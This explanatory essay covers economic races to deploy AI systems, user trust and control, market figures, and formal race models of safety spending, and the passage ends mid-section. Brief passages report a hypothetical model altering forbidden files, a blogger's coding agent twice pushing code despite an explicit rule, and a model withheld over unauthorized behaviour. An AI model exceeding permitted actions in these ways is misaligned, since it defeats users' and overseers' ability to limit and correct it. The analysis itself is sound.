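# Economic incentives to be first to deploy a working AI system, and the problems of trust and control they create

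## What it means to be first, to be trusted and to stay in control

AI companies compete to deploy working systems before their rivals do. The market leader can expect customers, revenue and investment that its followers do not get, so every company has a reason to release sooner and test less. Companies also have reasons to wait and test more, because customers pay little for a system they do not trust, and a company that cannot limit, correct or stop its own system can lose a great deal by releasing it. Research on these incentives comes partly from economics, where it began with patent races, and partly from work on AI safety. By 2026, company leaders were writing about them too.

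### A release decision

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that writes and repairs software well enough to sell. A rival will have a similar model in about four weeks. The laboratory's testers want three more months, because in a small share of trials the model changed files it had been told not to change, and they do not yet know why. If the laboratory waits, the rival will have the market to itself for roughly two months. If it releases now, it will have the market to itself for about four weeks, but a customer may run into the fault before the testers understand it.

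To *deploy* a system is to put it into use with real consequences, whether the users are customers or the company's own staff. A laboratory that sets a new model to work on its own research has deployed it, even if nobody outside has seen it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The software model in the example is an *agent*, a system that takes actions with tools or other software over many steps. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on the same mistake, for example by deleting a file, before a person sees it.

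By releasing now, the laboratory could win the *prize*, the extra value of leading the market rather than following. The prize is smaller than the model's total revenue, since the laboratory will sell the model either way, but it can still be very large. Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". The laboratory's *lead*, its distance in time or capability from the next developer, is four weeks. Real leads are not much longer. Amodei says that American frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

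*Safety effort* is the money, computing power and time used to test a system and make it safe rather than to get it sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the trade-off in terms of chips. A lab can use a chip to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, but only for one of these at a time. The paper's worked scenario assumes that half the computing power goes to stronger models, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. These shares don't describe any particular company. In the example, the testers are asking mostly for time, which is the hardest thing to give them when a rival is four weeks away.

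Anthropic faced such a decision in 2026. By Amodei's account, it had its Mythos-class models in February. It made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks, but a small group of partners in cyber defence could use them in the meantime. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company against a critic, and the size of the lead is his own estimate. Still, the case shows that besides releasing a model or waiting, a lab can deploy it to a few customers it knows and keep testing.

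Holding back a finished model also differs from *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this distinction. A laboratory may test one model for three months while training the next at full speed. Anthropic came closer to pacing in November 2026, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

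### Trust, trustworthiness and control

*User trust* is the willingness of a person or firm to rely on a system whose failures could hurt them. *Trustworthiness* is how reliable and safe the system actually is. The stray file changes in the example make the model less trustworthy from the start, but they don't affect users' trust until users hear of them. *Control* is people's ability to see what a system does and to limit, correct and stop it. A firm can keep an unreliable agent under control by letting it work only on copies of the files. An agent that nobody could stop if it went wrong is out of control, even if it is very reliable.

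Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that control depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. The last condition is not an engineering matter, because a company may have an off switch and a strong commercial reason not to use it.

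A system can have its users' trust, be under control, both, or neither. A robot that sorts parts in a car factory is a fair example of both. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines, robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96 percent of the time at sorting parts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The task is narrow, the manufacturer knows roughly how often the robot fails, and the factory can presumably stop the line.

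Users often trust coding agents that they do not control. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, describes one such case. The blogger runs coding agents every day with a file of rules about what they may not do. One agent twice sent code to a remote repository even though a rule in capital letters forbade it. He concluded that a written rule is only a request, and that a firm limit requires code that blocks the action. He still uses the agents, and their sellers earn as much from him as they would if the agents followed the rules.

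In June 2026, OpenAI could decide who got access to GPT-5.6, but the US government had security concerns about a general release. It asked the company to stagger the release, with approval customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). The distrust came from the government rather than from buyers. Control over access also does not show how well OpenAI could control what the model did once a customer had it.

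According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and spoke of a need to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI could still withhold the model, which is a crude form of control, but it apparently could not trust the model to stay within its limits.

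It also matters who has control. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and sells access can watch how customers use it, change its safeguards and close an account. Anthropic uses that position to offer one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, goes only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to enterprise customers of a security product, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains. The customer controls which files and accounts an agent may touch, which actions need a person's approval, and when to switch the agent off. Giving the developer more control can reduce the customer's. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests, and a vendor can raise a price or retire a model that a customer's software depends on.

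Open-weight models shift control from the developer to the customer. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it processes information. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* describes how publishing them lets anyone customise the model and run it without the developer's service. Customers no longer depend on the developer's prices or retirement dates, but the developer can no longer watch what users do or recall the copies if it finds a fault.

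### Who competes, and what "first" can mean

Five American companies were at or near the frontier in late 2026: OpenAI with its GPT models, Anthropic with Claude, Google with Gemini, Meta with Muse, and Elon Musk's xAI (some reports call it SpaceXAI) with Grok. Their Chinese rivals included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu. Chinese labs, the French company Mistral, Meta and OpenAI release open-weight models, though Meta and OpenAI also sell closed ones.

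These companies release models days apart. In November 2026, according to TecAdmin, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Which company led depended on the measure. Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, PYMNTS reported. On the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level at about 174, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work so closely.

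A company can be first to a capability, to a product or to a large customer base. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had Mythos's capability for four months before most customers could buy it. Google has a different kind of advantage in a workplace agent, new in October 2026, that connects to the systems a business already has. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* counts such an agent as a win in distribution and points out that a lead in a public benchmark is not revenue. It adds that no lab has defined winning in a filing.

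The distinction matters for safety because the risks of haste depend on what a company is racing for. A company racing for a capability may train a stronger model before it understands the current one. A company racing to release a product is likely to cut back on testing before release, which is the choice in the opening example. A race for customers probably puts the most pressure on price and on how much access customers initially give an agent to their own systems.

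Labs that want influence lose by falling behind, just as labs that want profit do. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic describes its presence at the frontier as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs in front than to leave that position to others. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practice is possible and rivals copy it to attract recruits and customers. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy draws rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for good practice, which does more harm than good if the good practice is not good enough.

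### Three ideas from economics

In a *contest for a prize*, a competitor's earnings depend on its rank. Suppose two labs each have an even chance at a prize of $10 billion, and a lab can raise its chance to 60 percent by cutting a month of testing. If only one lab makes the cut, its expected winnings rise by $1 billion. If both do, their chances return to even, and each has lost a month of testing.

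An *externality* is a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. With AI the cost is often a risk, which economists measure by the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Suppose three labs have equal stakes, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. A lab that speeds up bears a third of the extra expected loss, and its two rivals bear the rest. The part it ignores is the *hazard externality*. A *common rule*, a limit on speed that binds every competitor, could take account of all three shares. But if the labs chose the rule to suit their joint interest, it would leave out losses to the public and could still be too lax.

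Buyers cannot see the quality of some goods, and the textbook case is a used car. The seller knows the state of the gearbox and the buyer does not, so the buyer offers the price of an average car, and people with good cars have little reason to sell. Similarly, a customer of the laboratory in the example cannot tell whether it tested for three months or three days. Companies also cannot easily prove that they took care. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run that the company says it postponed. Companies do publish reports on the risks of their models, but thezvi thinks that a company could game them, and that outside evaluators are not getting the full access that labs promised them. As long as buyers cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, both can charge the same price, and the careful lab pays for the extra testing itself.

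### From patent races to AI races

Economists worked out much of this before anyone applied it to AI. Loury in 1979, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980, modelled patent races, in which firms spend on research to reach an invention first. In 1985 Fudenberg and Tirole studied pre-emption, in which a firm moves early to secure an advantage over its rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, summarise this literature as showing that competition can speed up innovation but under some conditions weakens the incentive to innovate. These economists were mainly concerned with the efficiency of research. In 2016 Armstrong and colleagues considered safety, modelling an AI race in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in 2018, and Askell and colleagues in 2019, examined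 how strategic competition, and even talk of a race, may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. By September 2026 the head of a frontier lab, Amodei (2026), was warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition need not have that effect, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome. Most of this work is theory, and Fernández Domingos and Han, who ran an experiment, still described the direct evidence in 2026 as limited.

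## What the first company to deploy gains, and how long the gain lasts

The first company to deploy an AI system gains what it earns before rivals sell similar systems, plus any advantage it keeps afterward. It doesn't get a legal monopoly for being first, as the winner of a patent race does, usually for about twenty years. Rivals can sell a similar system as soon as they have built one, and customers can leave.

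### Where the gain comes from

Revenue is the most direct gain. Labs bill business customers by the *token*, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, a million tokens cost $60 when OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 in 2020. By early 2026, a million tokens from an economy model of similar or better quality cost $0.10. Flagship prices did not fall in the same way, because they included a reasoning premium that averaged 31.5x. A lab can charge such a premium only until a rival matches its model.

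Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company wrote that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. Some of that revenue came from existing customers moving to a newer Claude, so the figure does not show how much Anthropic would have lost by releasing later.

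A lab also learns from deploying its system. An agent used in thousands of firms encounters file systems, work habits and odd requests that testers didn't anticipate, and the lab can turn each failure into a new test or training data. Its engineers also learn how to run the model more cheaply. A rival that deploys a month later gets a later start on all of this. But customers with confidential material may not want a lab to keep what they send. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists data retention among the problems that held Anthropic back in the third quarter.

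Switching costs can keep customers with the first company after a rival arrives. A firm that changes supplier has to rewrite instructions it tuned for one model, retest its software, repeat its security review and retrain its staff. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many suppliers' models. It argues that the first model to meet a need gets built into the customer's work, and that technical dependence and habit then make it hard to leave.

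Being first helps less with distribution, where older companies already have an advantage. Google has a billion Gemini users, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public*. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, but they also sell their own. Anthropic warns that cloud providers could favour their own models in price, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic is building its own route to customers, and its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose 26-fold in a year, to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*.

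Capital and computing power probably matter more. A leading lab can raise money on better terms, buy more chips and train a stronger model, which helps it keep its lead. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised a further $26 billion privately from a group that included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Microsoft and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of these investors make or supply the chips that every lab needs. AI companies also raced to list their shares. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts thought that listing first could be decisive because investors might not want two huge AI offerings at once.

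The listing also made thousands of Anthropic's employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A lab whose shares are rising can use them to attract recruits in a way that a struggling rival cannot. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so a few dozen good researchers make a difference. The recruiting advantage may not last, since employees who have become rich can afford to leave.

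The last gain, and the hardest to value, is that a lab can use its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### The size of the stakes

AI companies usually describe their size by a *run rate*, which is recent revenue extended to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company earned only $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Its accounts support the $81 billion figure fairly well. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion over a year, which is close to the $71 billion run rate at the end of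 that quarter.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed insiders, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. In 2025 it took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

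The two run rates are not strictly comparable. Anthropic reports revenue gross, counting the full price when a partner resells its models. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that this inflates its figures relative to those of companies that report net. Confusion over methods also led investors to estimate OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion in the autumn. They had calculated $40 billion for August using Anthropic's method, then applied the 70 percent growth that OpenAI reported. The real figure was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI separately projected $70 billion for the end of the year, but it was still far below that at the end of November.

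Valuations are even less certain. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and restricted shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers had put its fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some considered $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. By early December the shares stood 45 percent above the offer price. The research firm New Constructs had estimated the company's value at $150 billion. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. El Cronista calculates that to be worth $1.4 trillion at ten times its sales, a company needs $140 billion of revenue a year, 73 percent more than Anthropic's run rate in October.

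Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to spend far more than their current revenue. By 30 September Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is eleven times its October revenue run rate. TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion of this as firmly owed and treats much of the rest as cancellable or planned. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade, about fifteen times its annualised revenue.

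The headline losses are a less useful measure of the business. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into its shares. Its operating loss was $693 million (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO*, 2026). OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in the third quarter alone (Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). OpenAI therefore depends far more than Anthropic on investors' patience.

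### What older industries suggest

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), the classic account, describes three ways an early entrant can stay ahead: it can keep a technological lead, take scarce assets first, or win buyers who then find it costly or risky to switch. The paper gives as much attention to the advantages of followers, who can copy the pioneer, wait until it is clear what customers want, and move to a newer technology while the pioneer is still tied to the old one. On copying, it cites a 1981 study by Mansfield and colleagues, which found that imitators spent about 65 percent of what the innovator had spent, and that rivals had imitated 60 percent of patented innovations within four years.

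Golder and Tellis tested the idea in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). In earlier surveys, pioneers had an average market share of around 30 percent, but those surveys covered only surviving firms and often relied on a company's own account of whether it had been first. Golder and Tellis instead used records from the time for about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average share was 10 percent, and that a pioneer still led in only 11 percent of the categories. The companies that led early in a market's growth had an 8 percent failure rate and an average share of 28 percent. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer.

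These were mostly consumer goods, and 13 years is longer than commercial language models have existed. Still, the market for AI in large firms has so far followed a similar course. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and Anthropic launched Claude publicly only in early 2023. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), citing industry surveys, puts OpenAI's share of firms' spending on language models at 50 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12 to 40 percent over the same period, and Google's from 7 to 21. OpenAI did not fail, but it lost first place to Anthropic, an early follower that had concentrated on business customers.

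### Whether customers stay

The technical lead does not last long. TechCentral.ie notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has remained the best for long, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. A customer that can wait four months can often get the performance of today's best model for much less. Morningstar, an investment research company, calculates that the price of a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and late 2026.

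Customers change suppliers more slowly than the technology advances. The survey figures in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* show that only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Firms tend to add a second lab rather than drop the first, which favours the first supplier but also lets rivals in.

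*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and found that customers take up a new model quickly and that its use settles within weeks. Some releases mostly took customers from competing models, while others mostly brought in new customers. Many applications used several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them. More firms were using several models than before, but most still did most of their work with one. The economists interpret this as a sign of experimentation, in which a firm may try a new model and then return to its usual supplier.

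Lower prices alone did not get many customers to switch models in 2025. In a passage quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models of equal intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30 percent. They also estimated that a 10 percent price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10 percent, so a lab that has fallen behind cannot expect to earn much more by charging less.

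Closed models from all makers held about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs held only 23 percent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), although their absolute use was still rising. The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, but the drop is far too large for that to explain. On Vercel, another platform that routes requests, open-weight models' share of the text rose from 13 percent in April to more than half in August.

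A lab can keep most of the revenue in a market even after losing most of the traffic. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, TechCentral.ie reports. Customers had apparently moved their low-cost, high-volume work to open models and kept paying for Claude where mistakes have serious consequences.

OpenRouter also covers a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates its share at just under 1 percent. Its users chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are likely to switch more than a bank that has built Claude into its software. But large customers are not locked in either. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic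 makes money* calls the revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual".

A handful of companies take most of the money in AI, largely because few others can afford to train a frontier model, but the order among them keeps changing. Nagle and Yue describe two views of where the market is heading, and this evidence fits neither very well. Some people fear an oligopoly in which the winner takes most of the market, and others expect capable open models to turn AI into a commodity, which customers buy on price. Being first among the leaders is worth less, and for less time, than the valuations might suggest, although being one of them is still worth a great deal.

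### What a month's lead is worth

The gain from deploying first depends heavily on customer loyalty. Suppose that customers spend $1 billion a month on a new kind of agent, and that two labs can make it equally well but one deploys a month before the other. In that month the first lab takes the whole $1 billion, so the gap between the two labs' revenues is $1 billion. After the rival arrives, customers gradually move towards an even split. The gap halves every month if loyalty is weak and shrinks by 10 percent a month if it is strong. The total gain from deploying first is the sum of the monthly gaps, which comes to $2 billion with weak loyalty and $10 billion with strong loyalty.

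| Customer loyalty | Prize if no better model ever appears | Prize if a new model restarts the race after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (gap halves each month) | $2.0 billion | about $2.0 billion |
| Strong (gap shrinks 10 percent a month) | $10 billion | $4.7 billion |

When customer loyalty is weak, the first company to deploy makes half of its total gain in the first month. When loyalty is strong, most of the gain comes later, and the next generation of models cuts the total by more than half. The table may overstate this loss because it is based on the assumption that a new model erases the first company's advantage, and many firms upgrade with their existing supplier.

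These figures are revenue, from which costs must be subtracted. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, according to El Cronista. At that rate, the six-month gains fall to about $0.9 billion if customer loyalty is weak and $2.1 billion if it is strong, before other costs. A fault that cost the lab $1 billion in refunds, damages and lost customers would therefore wipe out the gain from a month's lead only if loyalty were weak.

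Market growth can also keep the first company's lead from shrinking in dollars. Anthropic's run rate rose 14 percent in October 2026. If the whole market for the new agent grew that fast, the dollar gap under strong loyalty would not shrink, because growth would more than offset the 10 percent lost. A company in a fast-growing market therefore has good reason to hurry even for a modest lead, and less reason once growth slows.

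### Why companies race for a short advantage

A lost month can cost a lab with enormous fixed commitments more than that month's sales. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use and can use less, but much of its own spending on computing is fixed. It has contracts worth $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon that it must pay "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Slower growth than it expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Investors know this, and they react as much to whether revenue is rising or falling as to its level.

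When OpenAI's flat revenue became public in December 2026, shares in SoftBank, one of its largest backers, fell 7 percent in Tokyo, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). OpenAI had $50 billion of annualised revenue, but it was in trouble because that figure had stopped rising. It had already cut the size of its funding round and lowered the valuation it sought, and Landymore cites a Financial Times report that it was struggling to close even a reduced round of $20 billion. It still had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so the trouble threatened its plans rather than its survival that winter.

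The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the slowdown largely on GPT-6.2, which users received less warmly than GPT-6. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, when most of the two flat months had already passed. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had no new flagship in October, and this may have hurt sales as much as the disappointing release did in November. That is an inference from the timing, and OpenAI has not explained the slowdown. If it is right, OpenAI lost revenue by being cautious just when it needed to impress investors. The episode also shows that a new release does not guarantee more revenue.

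The other motive is the belief that some later lead will be decisive. On this view, labs have kept overtaking one another because models have done little of the work of building their successors. Once a model can do most of that work, the first lab to have it would improve faster than the others and never be caught. A lead today would then be valuable mainly because it helps a lab be ahead at that point.

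A model that speeds up research can widen the leader's lead in capability without lengthening it in time. Suppose one lab is three months ahead and its new model triples the speed of research. In the three months before the second lab has an equal model, the first does nine months' worth of ordinary research, so the gap in capability triples. But the second lab's model then triples its speed too, so it covers the same research in three months and is still three months behind. The lead grows in time only if something else holds the follower back. The leader may have more chips, keep its methods secret, or draw away the customers and investors the follower depends on.

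A leader may not be able to do this for long. Rivals have repeatedly caught up within months, partly by copying, and Google has far more money than Anthropic and makes its own chips. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a model that thinks of ideas three times as fast does not increase the supply of chips. Training can also fail. Anthropic tells investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". And a company that is raising money has an incentive to describe its lead as the start of a permanent advantage.

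None of this refutes the belief, because the record of rapid catching up comes from a period when people still did most of the research. A wide gap in capability that lasted only three months might also be enough, for instance if the leader used it to win most of the large customers. This possibility can affect a company's decisions even if the company thinks it unlikely. If its directors see a 5 percent chance that leading at the right moment would secure a business worth $1 trillion, that chance is worth $50 billion to them, more than ten times the gain from a six-month lead in the example with strong loyalty.

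## How a prize for arriving first reduces spending on safety

Four mathematical models, dating from 2013 to November 2026, describe how a race for a prize can lead companies to spend less on safety than they would like. Each starts with a few assumptions about what companies want and calculates what they would then do. The models show which conditions make the problem worse, which is hard to see from a single company's decisions. However, the results are not measurements of real labs, and some depend heavily on numbers the modellers chose.

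### How much safety a lead can pay for

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and later models often build on it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster. The losers never finish, so their safety levels don't affect the risk.

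A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's *enmity*. Between companies, enmity can be the prize for arriving first as a share of the value of winning, without any hatred. If a lab expects $10 billion as the leader and $6 billion as a follower, the prize is $4 billion and its enmity is 0.4. With an enmity of 1, a follower gets nothing, so losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

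Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of D and chooses a safety level q. The second team can win only by making up for its lower capability, so it has to choose a safety level just below q − D. It then succeeds with a probability of about q − D, and its expected payoff is the same number. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)q, because the leader succeeds with probability q and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

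(1 − e)q ≥ q − D, which simplifies to q ≤ D/e.

If the leader chooses more safety than that, the second team chooses less to get ahead, the leader gives up a little safety to regain first place, and the two continue until the leader's safety has fallen to D/e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, but explain it in one sentence without the algebra. D/e is the highest stable level of safety. Lower levels can also be stable, because a second team that expects to lose gives up nothing by choosing very little safety, and the leader must then keep its own safety low to stay in front. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, any safety level from 0.2 to 0.5 is stable. Armstrong and colleagues use the top of this range, so their risk figures are the lowest it allows.

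For a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level depends heavily on the size of the prize. If enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4 it can maintain 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. At 0.2 or less it can maintain full safety, and the risk is zero. When enmity is 1, a follower gets nothing for losing, so it will drop all its precautions if that gives it any chance of winning. A leader with a safety level of 0.2 is just fast enough to beat a rival that takes no precautions.

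The laboratory in the opening example had a lead of four weeks, and its testers wanted about thirteen weeks of testing. If each week adds the same amount of safety and thirteen weeks make the model fully safe, the lead is a little over 0.3 of the testing needed. If a follower gets nothing, the laboratory can justify only about four weeks of testing. If following earns 70 percent as much as leading, enmity is 0.3, and the laboratory can justify all thirteen weeks.

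The risk also depends on how much a team can gain by skipping safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum makes differences in capability matter more relative to differences in safety. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the average risk is 83 percent when the maximum is 0.5, 67 percent when it is 1, and 42 percent when it is 2. If capability hardly matters, no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which taking risks gains a team little.

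### Why careless developers find imitators

The teams in that model make one choice and race to the end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into many rounds, and its developers learn by copying whoever earns the most. A careful developer pays for its precautions and works at a speed of 1. A careless one works s times as fast, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything it has earned. The fastest developer wins a large final prize, and developers also share some revenue in every round.

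If the final prize is far larger than the revenue along the way, only four payoffs matter, which the table lists for a prize of 1. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per unit of time, so finishing s times as fast multiplies a payoff by s.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two careful developers split the prize. A careful developer that meets a careless one arrives second and gets nothing. If everyone is careless, everyone is faster but also at risk, so developers are jointly better off careful when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2. That is the case when

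p > 1 − 1/s.

Careful behaviour may still fail to spread. A developer that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival can compare the averages of the two rows. Care brings an average of 1/4 and carelessness an average of 3(1 − p)s/4, so care comes out ahead only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At any risk between them, all developers would earn more if all were careful, but carelessness spreads. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, two careful developers earn 0.5 each and two careless ones earn 0.3 each. But a developer that turns careless while its rival stays careful earns 0.6, and the rival earns nothing. Han and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 developers, some of whom started careful, then copied their rival's last move. Careless developers took over at a risk of 60 percent, while careful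 developers and those who copied their rival prevailed at 90 percent.

Near the top of the range, developers have less to gain from turning careless against a careful rival, and the main problem is mistrust. At a risk of 70 percent, a developer that does so can expect 0.45, less than the 0.5 from staying careful. Developers who were sure that their rivals would stay careful would have no reason to change. But a careful developer gets nothing if its rival turns out to be careless, whereas a careless one can expect at least 0.2 against either kind of rival. Carelessness therefore still tends to win in a mixed population.

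Han and colleagues find that when the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, developers do best if all of them are careless, and regulation could do harm. But they count only the developers' own earnings. A 30 percent risk may be worth taking for a company that can lose no more than its investment, but the same setback could hurt customers and bystanders, who have no chance at the prize. Han and colleagues also checked what happens if a setback harms the rival, though not the public. The thresholds stayed the same, because a careful developer that has already lost the race has little left to lose.

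### Why firms race when they expect to lose by it

Developers who copy one another can reach a bad outcome that none of them intended. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that firms that calculate correctly can reach one too. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

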